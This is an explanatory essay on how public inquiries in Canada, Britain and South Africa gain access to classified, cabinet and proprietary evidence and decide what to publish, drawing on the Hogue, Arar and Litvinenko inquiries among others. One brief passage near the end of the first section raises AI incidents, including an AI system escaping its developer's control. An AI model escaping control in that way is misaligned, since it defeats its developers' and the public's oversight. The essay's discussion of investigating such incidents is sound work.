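# Classified Evidence in Public Inquiries and the Investigation of AI Incidents

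## Public inquiries and the kinds of secrets they meet

A public inquiry is an independent, temporary investigation of a matter of public concern, such as a disaster, a scandal or a failure of government. A government sets it up, but someone outside the government, usually a serving or retired judge, runs it. Most inquiries have legal powers to obtain evidence. Canadians call it a commission of inquiry, or just a commission, and the person in charge is the commissioner. In Britain that person is the chair. An inquiry ends with a report on what happened, which normally includes recommendations that the government does not have to follow.

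In *Public inquiries*, a paper for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) counted 27 inquiries under way across the UK in December 2025, the most on record. Ministers had launched 63 in the twenty years since 2005, up from 41 in the previous twenty. Many of these can hear nearly all their evidence in public. An inquiry into spies, soldiers or police informants can't, though its purpose is also to tell the public what happened.

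### Who sets one up, and with what powers

Canada's federal *Inquiries Act* (1985) allows the Governor in Council, in practice the cabinet, to order an inquiry into any matter connected with the good government of the country whenever it thinks one expedient. The order sets the terms of reference, which state in writing what the commissioner must investigate. A commission has no authority outside those terms, but it has a high degree of independence within them, as the Canadian judge John Gomery explained in *The Pros and Cons of Commissions of Inquiry*.

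British ministers have similar control under the Inquiries Act 2005. They decide whether to hold an inquiry, choose the chair and set the terms. In *Public inquiries*, a briefing paper for the Nuffield Foundation, Williams (2026) objects that the minister who decides is often the one closest to the suspected wrongdoing. The chair of the Infected Blood Inquiry, which examined how British patients came to receive contaminated blood products, made the same complaint. Ministers can also set up inquiries outside the Act, which have no power to compel witnesses, but some of these still do well. The Hillsborough Independent Panel, for example, uncovered long-suppressed facts about the deaths of 97 Liverpool football supporters.

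A Canadian commissioner can summon any witness, take evidence on oath and demand any documents the investigation requires, and has the same power as a civil court to enforce attendance and testimony. The main duty that comes with these powers is fairness, so a commissioner may not report against anyone until that person has had reasonable notice of the alleged misconduct and a full opportunity to answer it. People and organisations with a stake in the matter can apply for standing, which often brings rights to see evidence and question witnesses.

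The Inquiries Act contains no exception for state secrets. The limits come from other statutes and from the terms of reference.

### The Foreign Interference Commission

In February 2023 Canadian media published a series of stories about Chinese interference in the 2019 and 2021 federal elections, some drawing on what seemed to be leaked intelligence from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), Canada's civilian intelligence agency. The government first appointed David Johnston, a former governor general, as an independent special rapporteur. He reported in May that interference was real, that the leaks were misleading without their full context, and that nobody had reason to question the validity of either election. The House of Commons voted for him to step aside, and he resigned on 9 June, saying his role was too mired in political controversy. On 7 September 2023 the government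 created the Foreign Interference Commission. All four recognised parties agreed on its terms and on the commissioner, Marie-Josée Hogue, a judge of the Quebec Court of Appeal. She published an initial report on 3 May 2024 and the final one, *Public Inquiry Into Foreign Interference in Federal Electoral Processes and Democratic Institutions*, on 28 January 2025. Most commissions never handle classified documents, but Hogue (2025) reports that about 80% of the nearly 50,000 documents the government gave her were classified.

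### Trials, regulators and committees

An inquiry can't decide whether a particular person broke a particular law, as a criminal trial does. This boundary is clearest in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Attorney General) v. Canada (Commission of Inquiry on the Blood System)* (1997). The case arose from Justice Horace Krever's inquiry into how thousands of Canadians had contracted HIV and hepatitis C from blood and blood products. On the last scheduled day of hearings, the commission sent confidential notices warning people and companies that they might face findings of misconduct, and many recipients went to court to stop it from making those findings.

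The court rejected the challenge to the notices. It held that a commission has no authority to determine legal liability and need not follow a court's rules of evidence. A commission may find misconduct where its terms of reference require that, but the commissioner should avoid wording that reads like a criminal verdict or a ruling on civil liability. The distinction is fine, and the judges accepted that many of the notices came close to alleging every element of civil liability. Baxter Corporation, which had supplied documents and witnesses without asking for standing, argued that it should be treated differently. The court disagreed, finding that Baxter had taken a calculated risk and had to accept the consequences.

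The looser rules of evidence matter a good deal when the evidence is secret. Much intelligence is inadmissible in a criminal court, as Hogue points out, and an accused person has the right to see and answer the evidence. A commissioner can read and rely on the same intelligence. This disadvantages anyone whom a commissioner criticises based on a document they aren't allowed to see, because notice of the allegation is much less useful without the evidence behind it.

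A regulator's enforcement case is also about breaches of a law, though it need not end in court. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the country's election statute, reviewed claims of interference in Vancouver-area contests in 2021. Her office closed the file in August 2024 for lack of sufficient evidence of an offence, but said that what it had learned pointed to attempts to influence the Chinese Canadian community. As an enforcement body, the office could then do no more than pass the information on, which it did. Such information is closer to a starting point for a commission like Hogue's, whose terms covered what foreign states had tried to do, who in government knew, and what they did about it.

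Parliamentary committees can ask broad questions too, but their members belong to political parties and their work depends on Parliament's calendar. In May 2024 the House of Commons asked one of its committees to study a hacking campaign against parliamentarians by a group with alleged links to China. The committee heard 22 witnesses between June and November but had not finished when prorogation ended the session in January 2025.

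Canada also has a National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, whose members all hold Top Secret clearance. The committee delivered a classified report on foreign interference to the prime minister in March 2024, and a public version followed on 3 June. Parts of that version alarmed parliamentarians and the public, and on 11 June the House asked Hogue to examine some of its findings. The committee's members had been able to read the classified material, but this didn't settle the matter for people without clearance.

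### Why the work has to be open

The usual argument for openness comes from the Westray coal mine disaster, in which an underground explosion killed 26 people. Nova Scotia appointed Justice K. Peter Richard in May 1992 to investigate. Mine employees facing charges tried to stop his hearings, arguing that compelled testimony and publicity would destroy their right to silence and their chance of a fair trial. A provincial appeal court put the hearings on hold. The Supreme Court of Canada lifted the hold in *Phillips et al. v. Richard, J* (1995), on the narrow ground that the accused had by then chosen trial by a judge alone, so there was no jury for the publicity to sway.

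Five of the nine judges went no further than that. Justice Peter Cory, with two colleagues, went on to explain what inquiries are for, in the passage that people quote. Governments call inquiries when the public is shocked or has stopped believing official accounts. An inquiry's first job is to find the facts, and it is well placed to do so because it is independent like a court, has wide powers to investigate, and is ideally nonpartisan. Its second job is to restore confidence, and Cory gave weight to both the commissioner's standing and the "open and public nature of the hearing". People who can watch the evidence come out don't have to take the conclusion on trust. He also acknowledged the cynical view that governments use inquiries to put off acting.

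Hogue adopted this view. She wrote that an inquiry has to show the public the truth as well as tell it, and that a report that gives only conclusions or is heavily redacted is not enough. So she insisted on public hearings at every stage. In the summary volume, Hogue reports that the inquiry heard more than 150 witnesses over 35 days of public hearings and several weeks of hearings in camera, meaning without the public and most participants.

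The evidence that openness restores trust is thin. The Johnston episode offers ambiguous support. Johnston and Hogue both concluded that foreign interference was real but had not decided who governed, yet a poll in late May 2023 found that 52% of Canadians still wanted a commission despite his work. His critics were also attacking his appointment as partisan, so the public may have wanted more independence as much as more openness. Williams found no systematic evaluation of whether British inquiries achieve their aims, and he calls the restoration of trust in each case a matter of conjecture. McKee and colleagues argue that long delays and neglected recommendations are now damaging trust in the inquiries themselves. They cite a review of 29 inquiries, which found that governments and other bodies had adopted just 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations. Cory's argument probably explains what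 an inquiry owes the public better than it predicts how the public will feel afterwards.

### What the secrets are

Classified information is government information whose release could injure the national interest. Canada grades it by how severe the injury could reasonably be: Confidential for limited or moderate injury, Secret for serious injury, and Top Secret for extremely grave injury. A parallel scale, Protected A, B and C, covers information whose release could injure other interests, such as a person's privacy or safety, and includes sensitive personal data.

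Some Top Secret material is also in a compartment, which adds rules on who may read, handle and share one kind of information. Signals intelligence, which agencies collect by intercepting or secretly accessing communications, has its own compartment, Special Intelligence (SI). SI contains two more restricted compartments, GAMMA for especially sensitive reporting and ECI for especially sensitive methods, each with its own subdivisions. A significant share of the most relevant material in Hogue's inquiry was in compartments.

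Rank alone doesn't entitle an official to read any of this material. The official first needs a security clearance, which a department grants after screening that becomes more intrusive as the level rises. Access to a compartment also requires what the agencies call indoctrination, a briefing and training for that compartment alone. Even then, officials may read a document only if their duties require it, a rule known as need to know, and some papers go only to a short list of named people. Need to know works badly for an inquiry, since investigators often can't tell which documents they need until they have read them.

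Officials classify a whole document by the most sensitive thing in it, so a single Top Secret sentence makes every page Top Secret. If an analyst writes a ten-page briefing almost entirely from newspapers but includes one line quoting an intercepted phone call, everyone who handles the briefing needs the clearance that line requires. The rule also applies when no single sentence is secret but a reader could combine the contents with other information to work out something that is. This is a sensible rule for storing and carrying paper but a poor guide to what the public may know, and Hogue thinks it leads to over-classification. Her 80% figure counts documents, and much of the text in them may have been harmless.

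Under originator control, the agency that created a document decides whether to lower or remove its classification. This matters most for information from allies. Canada imports more intelligence than it exports, and the foreign agency that supplies an item sets its classification level. If a CSIS report repeats that item, Canada needs the ally's consent before releasing it, because allies keep sharing only while they trust Canada to respect their terms. So even if a commissioner persuades her own government to release the item, a foreign agency that she has no power to summon can still block it.

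Classification levels, compartments and originator control come from government directives and agreements between agencies rather than from law, but Hogue's terms of reference obliged her to respect them. Statutes add to the protection. Under section 38 of the Canada Evidence Act, for example, she needed the Attorney General's consent or a Federal Court ruling to publish anything that could injure national security. Another law binds Hogue and her staff to secrecy for life and makes it a crime for them to reveal certain operational secrets.

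Cabinet confidences are a different kind of secret because releasing them may endanger nobody. They cover what ministers said to one another when making decisions together. The argument for protecting them is that ministers who expected publication might not speak freely, and the government would find it harder to present a united position afterwards. Hogue saw some papers containing cabinet confidences and called her access unprecedented.

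Exposure can put informants in physical danger. Canadian law protects the identities of confidential CSIS sources, covert CSIS employees and people who secretly help Canada's signals intelligence agency. The protection covers names and any other information that would tend to identify the person, and a small detail can be enough. If four people attended a meeting, a detailed account of the conversation suggests that one of them was the source.

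Witnesses may need secrecy too. Hogue met more than 100 members of 13 diaspora communities in private, because some feared that speaking openly would bring retaliation against them or their relatives abroad. Her terms of reference also forbade her to jeopardise ongoing police investigations.

Proprietary information, which includes trade secrets, is information a company keeps secret for commercial reasons. Hogue lists commercial competitiveness among the reasons for secrecy that a reasonable person would accept, though it played little part in an inquiry about spies and elections. Proprietary information has no equivalent of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and no public official grades the injury that its release would cause. The company decides what is secret, and its first concern is its market position.

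A serious AI incident is one in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm or escapes its developer's control. Such incidents raise a similar problem, except that the main holder of the secrets is a company. Unless a law or contract overrides it, the developer decides who may read the records of what its system did. This amounts to giving originator control to the party under investigation.

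## Getting secret evidence to the investigators

An inquiry must be able to read secret records before it can redact them, summarise them or question witnesses about them. Access depends on the kind of proceeding, what the terms of reference cover, whether the investigators can compel evidence, and which of them get security clearance. It also depends on having secure rooms and computers, and problems with these have delayed at least two inquiries for months. Ministers make most of these decisions, often before the chair has hired any staff.

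### Why an inquest could not use the Litvinenko files

Alexander Litvinenko, a former officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, died in London in November 2006 after swallowing radioactive polonium. In England, a coroner normally holds an inquest into a suspicious death to establish who died, and how, when and where. Sir Robert Owen, a High Court judge, took charge of Litvinenko's inquest. He wanted to examine whether the Russian state was responsible and whether British authorities could have prevented the death, and secret government files were relevant to both questions.

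In 2013 the Foreign Secretary claimed public interest immunity over those files. Under this British rule, a minister certifies that disclosing evidence would harm the public interest, and the judge or coroner weighs that harm against the value of the evidence. If the claim succeeds, nobody may rely on the evidence, including the coroner, who has usually read it to rule on the claim. A coroner has no power to hear it in a closed session without the family and then take it into account.

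Owen upheld most of the claim in May 2013. He would then have had to reach a verdict on Litvinenko's death without considering documents he knew about, and he thought the result could mislead the public, so he asked ministers for a statutory inquiry instead. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, refused because she wanted to see first what the inquest could achieve. Litvinenko's widow, Marina, challenged the refusal. In February 2014 the High Court held that Theresa May's reasons did not justify it and told her to decide again. That July, Theresa May announced an inquiry with Owen as chair.

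Public interest immunity applies to statutory inquiries too. But the Inquiries Act 2005 lets a minister or the chair restrict who attends a hearing and what anyone may publish. Ministers can therefore give the chair secret files and rely on those restrictions to protect them. In the Litvinenko inquiry, Owen heard the secret evidence in closed hearings and used it in his January 2016 report. He concluded that two Russians, Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitry Kovtun, had poisoned Litvinenko, probably under the direction of the FSB, and that President Putin had probably approved the operation.

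Outsiders can't easily judge how much the change of forum added. Owen thought the open evidence alone made a strong circumstantial case against the Russian state, and readers can't check what the closed evidence contributed. The inquiry could use secret evidence about Russia's conduct, but the government wrote its terms of reference to exclude Owen's second question, which was whether British authorities could have prevented the death.

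### Johnston's case against a Canadian inquiry

David Johnston, the special rapporteur who preceded Canada's Foreign Interference Commission, argued in May 2023 that moving the investigation to a public inquiry would achieve very little. He had read the intelligence behind the leaked stories but could publish only a small part of it. He reasoned that a commissioner would face the same obstacle, and would read the documents and question officials in private, then ask the public to trust the conclusions, as he was doing. He proposed to hold public hearings himself on the wider problem of foreign interference, and to let the two existing review bodies with access to secrets check his findings.

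His opponents replied that Canada had held such inquiries before. Justice Dennis O'Connor had investigated Canadian officials' role in the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer whom the United States sent to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. John Major, a retired Supreme Court judge, had examined the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight that killed 329 people. Both commissioners read secret intelligence, held some hearings in private and published substantial reports, despite disputes over what they could release.

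These precedents showed that a commission could do the work, but they didn't settle Johnston's actual point, which was that one would not tell the public more than he had. Hogue (2025), in *The Commission's Process and Annexes*, provides some later and better evidence on that. She agrees with Johnston that most of the material has to stay classified. But her commission received every document that the government had given to Johnston, the review bodies and the parliamentary committees, and those made up only a small minority of what it collected. Its lawyers also challenged the government's proposed redactions, and in many cases the government gave way.

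Part of the difference comes from Hogue's much broader mandate. Still, Johnston seems to have assumed that the nature of the evidence more or less fixed how much the public could learn. It turned out to depend partly on having lawyers whose job was to argue about what could be disclosed.

### What the government opened to Hogue

The Canadian cabinet issued four orders on the day it created the commission, and the first contained the terms of reference. Canadian law treats giving secrets to an inquiry and letting the inquiry publish them as separate decisions with separate procedures. Section 38 of the Canada Evidence Act, for example, lets officials give sensitive information to bodies listed in a schedule to the Act without the formal notice to the Attorney General that other disclosures in legal proceedings require.

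Commission counsel, the inquiry's own lawyers, requested documents from October 2023 until the end of the inquiry, and departments delivered them in waves. The first requests concerned the 2019 and 2021 elections and how information had moved through government. A second round, on the government's capacity to deter and counter interference, produced considerably more documents. Counsel later also asked for records about countries that the terms of reference did not name. About 5,000 more documents came from outside the government. People with confidential information could send it through a secure email address or an encrypted messaging service that only authorised counsel could open.

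The government gave Hogue's team documents with no redactions for national security, so the team could read the intelligence itself as well as official accounts of it. Departments did redact some passages for other reasons, such as to protect legal advice to the government or Cabinet secrecy, or because they considered the text irrelevant to her mandate.

Hogue had the power to summon documents and witnesses, but the commission did much of its investigation by agreement. Counsel interviewed about 150 people without compelling any of them. This was quick, but volunteers do not get the protection against self-incrimination that Canadian law gives to people who testify under compulsion. For witnesses who might face civil or criminal proceedings, counsel could write a statement of the expected evidence, which nobody could attribute to the witness.

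### Clearances, locked rooms and lifelong secrecy

Hogue found suitable staff quickly but then had to wait for them. Most needed Top Secret clearance and training in how to handle the documents, and many also had to be indoctrinated into compartments. The government tried to speed up the screening, but screening still delayed the start and slowed every later hire. Hogue had no experience of national security law, and few Canadian lawyers practise it. She recruited across the country and retained several advisers, mostly retired, who worked only when she needed them.

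A security clearance ends with the job, but the duty of secrecy can last for life. The Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act creates a category of people "permanently bound to secrecy". People enter it when the cabinet adds their current or former organisation to the Act's schedule, or when a senior official has them served with a notice. Anyone in the category who reveals special operational information, such as the identity of a confidential source, can go to prison for up to 14 years. It is also a crime for them to make a false claim that would qualify if it were true, because otherwise people could tell that a claim was false from the fact that a former insider was free to make it. The Act's public interest defence is narrow. A commission lawyer who came to think a published account was misleading would have few lawful ways to explain why.

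Top Secret papers also require a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room where staff work under strict security rules. Moving every lawyer to Ottawa for almost a year and a half would have been slow and very expensive, so the commission opened offices in Montreal and Toronto, each with access to a SCIF. In Ottawa, the SCIF and the ordinary offices were at first in separate places, and people inside the SCIF could not communicate with colleagues elsewhere. This lasted through late 2023 and early 2024, while the lawyers were reading documents, interviewing officials, holding closed hearings and planning the public ones. Hogue calls the arrangement "extraordinarily challenging".

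By March 2024, shortly before the first public hearings on the facts, it had become unworkable. The permanent office still wasn't ready, so the commission moved to a second temporary space where staff could use classified and public material together. It moved into its permanent office in August 2024, three months after publishing its initial report.

The Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, supplied the workspace and technology. Hogue insisted on hiring her own staff, independent of the federal government, but she depended on the government for rooms where they could read its classified information.

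### Cabinet papers

In Canada, Cabinet confidences have stronger protection than intelligence. When the government objects to releasing intelligence, a Federal Court judge can examine it and weigh the competing interests. But under section 39 of the Canada Evidence Act, once a minister or the Clerk of the Privy Council certifies that a document is a Cabinet confidence, a court must refuse disclosure without examining the document. A commission can see such documents only if the government agrees. Hogue counts five Canadian public inquiries, including hers, that have had this access.

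Hogue's terms of reference gave her four Cabinet documents from the start, all of which Johnston had already seen. They were memoranda to Cabinet, in which ministers propose a policy and ask their colleagues for a decision. After long negotiations, her lawyers obtained two more groups of documents. The first contained papers that national security officials had used to brief Cabinet and its committees, which helped her trace what ministers had learned. The second contained memoranda and related documents for her work on policy. The government released these late in the proceedings, and Hogue would have preferred them sooner, but she could still use them.

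She asked for the minutes and records of decisions relating to the memoranda and did not get them, so the commission could read what ministers had put before Cabinet but not the official record of how their colleagues responded. Her lawyers also asked the government several times to check whether passages it had blacked out as Cabinet confidences qualified, and the government restored some of the text.

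Despite these gaps, Hogue believes she had the information she needed to find out what had happened, although secrecy slowed her work and limited what she could publish. Her strongest evidence for this is the lack of national security redactions. The private hearings also let her ask officials questions that no one could have asked in public. She wrote a classified supplement for the details she had to leave out, and says it is brief and changes none of her conclusions.

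This is a commissioner's assessment of her own inquiry, and readers without clearance can't test it. It also describes a government that cooperated, under terms that every recognised party had accepted. Even where she knew the facts, Hogue could not make findings of misconduct against individuals, because she could not give them the required notice of the allegations. The evidence about them was classified, as were their names, and even a notice without details might have disclosed a secret. Before the hearings in autumn 2024, she announced that she would not seek to name anyone in Canada alleged to have engaged in interference.

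### Four failures of access

Patrick Finucane was a Belfast solicitor whom loyalist gunmen shot dead in 1989. The British government has admitted that the state colluded in his killing, and in 2024 it announced a public inquiry, now under Sir Gary Hickinbottom. The inquiry needs intelligence files from MI5, the Army and the Police Service of Northern Ireland, and it needs its own secure computers to handle them. As of 27 November 2026 it still did not have the computers, according to The Detail's *Pat Finucane inquiry faces continued failure to provide secure IT infrastructure* (2026). The Detail, an investigative news site in Northern Ireland, had exposed the problem in September, and it understands that the delay is because the government refused to approve the money.

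At a hearing that week the inquiry's senior lawyer, Matthew Hill, confirmed that the delay was "a factor that limits the speed at which the inquiry can progress". His team has meanwhile been working in government and police archives. He called this helpful but didn't make clear whether this access covers the sensitive intelligence. It also means the team has to read documents on the premises of organisations whose conduct the inquiry is examining. Nobody has said how long the delay will last. Finucane's widow, Geraldine, has been campaigning for an inquiry for 37 years. Hickinbottom hopes to say more about his programme in the new year.

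The Afghanistan Inquiry is a statutory inquiry under Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, an appeal court judge, into alleged unlawful killings by British special forces between 2010 and 2013. In December 2023 the head of the British Army (2023) told soldiers that the inquiry was "entitled to see all evidence of any classification" and that they could approach it without speaking to the Army first. But this entitlement is of limited use if the inquiry doesn't know what evidence exists.

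That same month, the inquiry held a week of public hearings on data that special forces staff had deleted from a server. The BBC later reported that backups of the server existed, but special forces had never given them to the military police, who wound down their own investigation in 2019. The legal right to the evidence had not been enough to obtain the backups, which went unexamined until the publicity of the hearings prompted someone to come forward.

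A much larger gap appeared in September 2026, when the Ministry of Defence told the inquiry about another 97 million files, of which it thought around 1,200 might be relevant. The files belonged to a large body of data that the ministry had previously considered mostly irrelevant, according to Afghan Paper's *کشف اسناد جنایات انگلیس در افغانستان* (2026), a Persian-language news report that draws on Reuters. On 22 September, the inquiry called a public hearing about the "significant and unexpected" increase, as Overton (2026) reported for the charity Action on Armed Violence in *Afghanistan Inquiry into SAS killings calls open hearing*. The ministry then apologised. Haddon-Cave said that the "somewhat casual way" it had informed him did not inspire confidence, according to Barker (2026), in *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*.

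The discovery means further delay, and Barker thinks the outcome could still be years away. The inquiry had already cost £58 million without publishing any findings, according to *Afghan Special Forces inquiry has cost £58m* (Overton, 2026), though that total predates the discovery and covers all of the inquiry's work. The ministry may have made an honest mistake about an enormous archive, but it had decided which documents mattered, and the inquiry could not check that decision until the ministry corrected it.

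In South Africa the obstacle was the law. The Madlanga Commission is investigating alleged criminal infiltration of the police and the justice system. *Madlanga commission told witness cannot disclose classified intelligence* (Seeletsa, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the commission's own lawyers, known there as evidence leaders, told it that disclosing classified intelligence is a criminal offence. The dispute arose over one witness's evidence and was about whether the commission has the authority to declassify documents. In the lawyers' view, the commission would lose the classified part of that witness's testimony. Canada had settled the equivalent question before Hogue heard anyone. She had no power to declassify, and an unresolved dispute would go to the Federal Court.

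Inquiries can also lose material after they have obtained it. In January 2015 British officials found that three discs were missing. They held information from the inquiries into the police shooting of Azelle Rodney and the murder of Robert Hamill, and from the inquest into the police shooting of Mark Duggan. ITPro's *Government inquiries rocked by data loss incidents* reports that the Ministry of Justice said it had no evidence of malice but did not know whether someone had thrown the discs away or still had them. All three proceedings had finished, so the loss did not affect their findings, but it put people whose details were on the discs at risk. The government said it would take steps to protect them. The police investigated, the ministry notified the data protection regulator, and the government ordered an independent review.

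## Deciding what may be made public

A commissioner who has read a secret document still needs permission to publish what it contains. In Canada the federal government can refuse, a judge can overrule the refusal, and the Attorney General can sometimes overrule the judge. In Britain a minister or the inquiry's chair can restrict publication, and judges become involved only if somebody challenges the decision. Canadian commissions have settled most disputes by negotiation, so the formal rules matter largely because each side knows what could happen if the talks fail.

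### Section 38, step by step

Section 38 of the Canada Evidence Act applies to trials and tribunals as well as inquiries. It covers information that the government is trying to protect because it relates to international relations, national defence or national security, and any other information whose release could injure those interests. To protect other kinds of information, such as a police informant's identity, the government can object under section 37, and then only a court can authorise release.

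As a first step, the Government of Canada's *Canada Evidence Act* (1985) requires anyone who expects to disclose protected information in a proceeding to tell the Attorney General in writing as soon as possible. Officials who aren't taking part in the proceeding may also give notice if they think such information is about to be disclosed.

Once someone has given notice, nobody may disclose the information in connection with the proceeding. The ban is automatic, so the government doesn't first have to show that disclosure would cause harm. It also covers the existence of the notice and of any court application that follows.

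The Attorney General then has 30 days to announce a decision, and may release everything, release part of it, attach conditions or refuse. Someone who wants to publish more can apply to the Federal Court, and the Attorney General can also apply at any time. Under section 38, an application is confidential unless the judge opens it, and the Attorney General always has the right to argue without the other side present. Instead of full release, the judge can order the release of a summary or a written admission of the facts. An order to release has no effect until the time for appeals has run out. Each side has 15 days to appeal to the Federal Court of Appeal, and another 15 after that court rules to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

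The rules are a little different for a commission on the Act's schedule, the list of bodies that may receive secrets without formal notice. Such a commission must notify the Attorney General and wait ten days before publishing anything sensitive. In the Arar case, a senior Justice Department official told the commissioner in writing that he could publish once the ten days had passed. On that reading, the government had to go to court if it wanted to prevent publication. In the Foreign Interference Commission's *Final Report* (2025), Marie-Josée Hogue describes a stricter rule, under which she needed either the Attorney General's consent or a court ruling. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a government that wants to protect a secret will apply to the court within the ten days.

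Even after a court orders the release of information, the Attorney General may personally issue a certificate under section 38.13 of the Canada Evidence Act that prohibits disclosure. The certificate must protect national defence, national security, or information that Canada obtained in confidence from a foreign entity or that relates to one. It lasts ten years, and the Attorney General can renew it. A party can ask the Federal Court of Appeal to review it, but the judge may only check whether the information is of a kind that a certificate can protect, and may not consider whether the public has a stronger interest in seeing it.

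Leah West, a law professor at Carleton University, had good grounds for telling Hogue's inquiry in January 2024 that the government, and ultimately the Attorney General, decides what may be made public (Canadian Press, carried by CKOM). Global News reported that David Lametti, as Attorney General, issued a certificate in the long-delayed prosecution of a man named Huang, whose conversations with the Chinese embassy CSIS had recorded. Lametti did so after deciding that he had no other options left.

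### The court's three questions

Federal Court judges decide section 38 disputes using a test that the Federal Court of Appeal set out in *Ribic*, a 2003 criminal case. The judge asks whether the information is relevant, whether its release would cause injury, and whether the public interest in releasing it outweighs the public interest in keeping it secret. Justice Simon Noël's judgment for the Federal Court (2007) in the Arar case gives the fullest account of how the test applies to an inquiry.

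Relevance is easy to show. The Attorney General argued that the disputed passages were irrelevant because they were about foreign agencies, while the inquiry was about the conduct of Canadian officials. Noël found them relevant, partly because the commissioner had said they were.

The Attorney General must satisfy the judge that release *would* cause injury, meaning that injury is probable. The automatic ban is broader and covers anything whose release *could* cause injury. The judge should accept the Attorney General's view if it is reasonable and has a factual basis. Judges defer because the government knows more about security than they do and answers to voters for its decisions.

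Noël set limits on what can count as injury. A court will not keep something secret if the main purpose is to spare the government embarrassment or criticism. The government also usually cannot protect information that is already public, but one exception is a leaked document that nobody has confirmed is authentic.

The Attorney General also relied on the "mosaic effect", the idea that a hostile reader could combine harmless-looking details into something damaging. This concern is real and hard to disprove, since almost any fact might be the one such a reader needs. Noël held that the mosaic effect alone will not usually justify withholding information, and that the government must give evidence of how it would apply to the particular information in dispute.

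If release would cause injury, the judge weighs the public interest in releasing the passage against the public interest in keeping it secret. Noël's factors included how serious the injury would be, how much the passage matters to the inquiry, whether human rights are at stake, and whether readers need the passage to understand a recommendation. Exposing a human source would be a very grave injury. If the only harm is that an agency loses control of some information, the judge is more likely to favour release.

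The commission had also asked the court to defer to the commissioner, who had spent more than two years on the evidence and had already applied the same test. Noël valued the commissioner's view but refused because the Act gives the decision to the court. A judge therefore gives the government the benefit of the doubt on injury but owes the commissioner no similar deference.

### Fifteen hundred words about Maher Arar

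Justice Dennis O'Connor, who ran the Arar inquiry, settled most of his disagreements with the government through discussion. Senior officials then reviewed the remaining disputes and allowed some passages to be published even though they saw a risk of harm. Ministers refused to release the rest. The public report, released on 18 September 2006, omitted about 1,500 words, roughly half of one per cent of the text.

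O'Connor gave notice that day that he considered the missing words fit to publish. The government said on 26 September that it would go to court but did not file its application until 6 December. In February 2007, in a separate case, *Toronto Star Newspapers Ltd v. Canada*, the court's chief justice ruled that automatically holding section 38 cases in private violated freedom of expression. The court then moved the non-sensitive documents in the Arar case into a public file and heard a day of public argument on 30 April. Closed hearings followed in May, and Noël ruled on 24 July, just over ten months after O'Connor's notice.

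The two sides before the court were more evenly matched than in most section 38 cases, where the person seeking the information has usually never seen it. The commission's lawyers had read all of it and took part in the closed hearings, from which only Arar and his lawyers were excluded.

Noël agreed partly with each side. His detailed reasons were secret. The Federal Court's *Public Reasons for Order* (2009), an edited version, appeared two years later with long stretches still blacked out. It sorts the disputed passages into eight groups, and an official summary of the reasons gives the outcome for most of them.

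Noël released passages about a confession that another Canadian, Ahmad El-Maati, had made in Syrian custody. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, had used the confession to apply for a search warrant without mentioning Syria's human rights record or the possibility of torture. The government argued that Syria had shared the confession in confidence, but Syrian military intelligence had handed it over without conditions and the information was already public. He also released references to the FBI's and CIA's interest in the case and their contact with Canadian police, both of which were already officially known.

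He kept secret the CIA's opinions of particular individuals and the FBI's assessment of Arar, because allies share such opinions on the understanding that Canada will not repeat them.

Syria's assessments of Arar were the hardest case. Noël accepted that releasing them would injure Canada's international relations, but he ordered their release because he thought the public should know that Canadian agencies had known of them and sought more information from a country that tortured detainees. Syria imprisoned Arar for most of a year. CTV News reported that, according to the assessments, the Syrians regarded him as a "nuisance" and "a minor actor" within a month of detaining him.

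The commission published the newly cleared text in August 2007, soon after the deadline for an appeal had passed. It showed that a CSIS officer in Washington had told his superiors about a trend in which the CIA and FBI sent suspects to other countries for harsher questioning, and had cited Arar as an example. JURIST's *Canada security service thought US would deport Arar for torture* (2007) quotes a memorandum from Jack Hooper, the service's deputy director, dated 10 October 2002, when Arar was already on his way to Syria. Hooper thought the Americans wanted Arar in Jordan, "where they can have their way with him".

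Word counts are therefore a poor measure of openness. The government could fairly say that it had released 99.5% of the report, but the rest included some of the worst evidence about the conduct of the agencies that wanted it kept secret. A commissioner who assures the public that nothing important is missing also makes it harder to argue later that the missing parts matter. O'Connor had written that he was satisfied with the published version and that it left out nothing essential, and Noël took this into account when weighing the public interest. He kept CSIS's own assessment of Arar secret partly because the report was already so thorough.

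### Restriction notices and orders in Britain

British inquiries start from a presumption of openness. Section 18 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* requires the chair to take reasonable steps to let the public follow hearings and see the evidence. Under section 19, a minister can limit this access by giving the chair a restriction notice at any time before the inquiry ends, and the chair can limit it by making a restriction order. Both the notice and the order can cover who attends a hearing and what anyone may publish.

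The same test applies to the minister and the chair. A restriction is lawful if another law requires it, or if the minister or chair considers that it would help the inquiry do its job or is necessary in the public interest. They must consider how far secrecy might stop the inquiry from allaying public concern, what harm secrecy would prevent, any promise of confidentiality attached to the information, and whether openness would cause delay or expense. The Act's examples of harm include death, damage to national security and the disclosure of commercially sensitive information. Canada's section 38 has no category for trade secrets, so a company there would have to rely on another ground.

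Anyone can ask the chair for a restriction order. The Omagh Bombing Inquiry, which is examining the 1998 attack in Northern Ireland, explains how to apply in its *Protocol on applications for restriction orders* and says there that it will ordinarily publish all evidence shown at its hearings. Chairs can change or cancel their own orders but can't cancel a minister's notice, and the minister can't cancel an order while the inquiry is running. Restrictions on publication last indefinitely unless they include an end date. Once the inquiry is over, only the minister can lift them, but they stop binding public authorities in relation to information those authorities already hold in their own right.

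Apart from these restrictions and public interest immunity, the Act also protects information that could damage the economy if revealed. If the government, the Bank of England or a financial regulator warns of such a risk, the panel must keep the information private unless the public interest in revealing it outweighs the risk.

A separate power covers the final report. Whoever publishes it, normally the minister, may withhold material that the law protects or that the public interest requires them to withhold. The factors in section 25 are much the same as those for restrictions, including commercial sensitivity. Ministers can transfer the job of publishing to the chair, along with the power to withhold, as the Prime Minister did for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. That inquiry's *Inquiry report security check Protocol* (2024) provides for a security check of each report that draws on sensitive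 material, to confirm that nothing in it needs to be withheld. Government departments advise the chair, who makes the decision.

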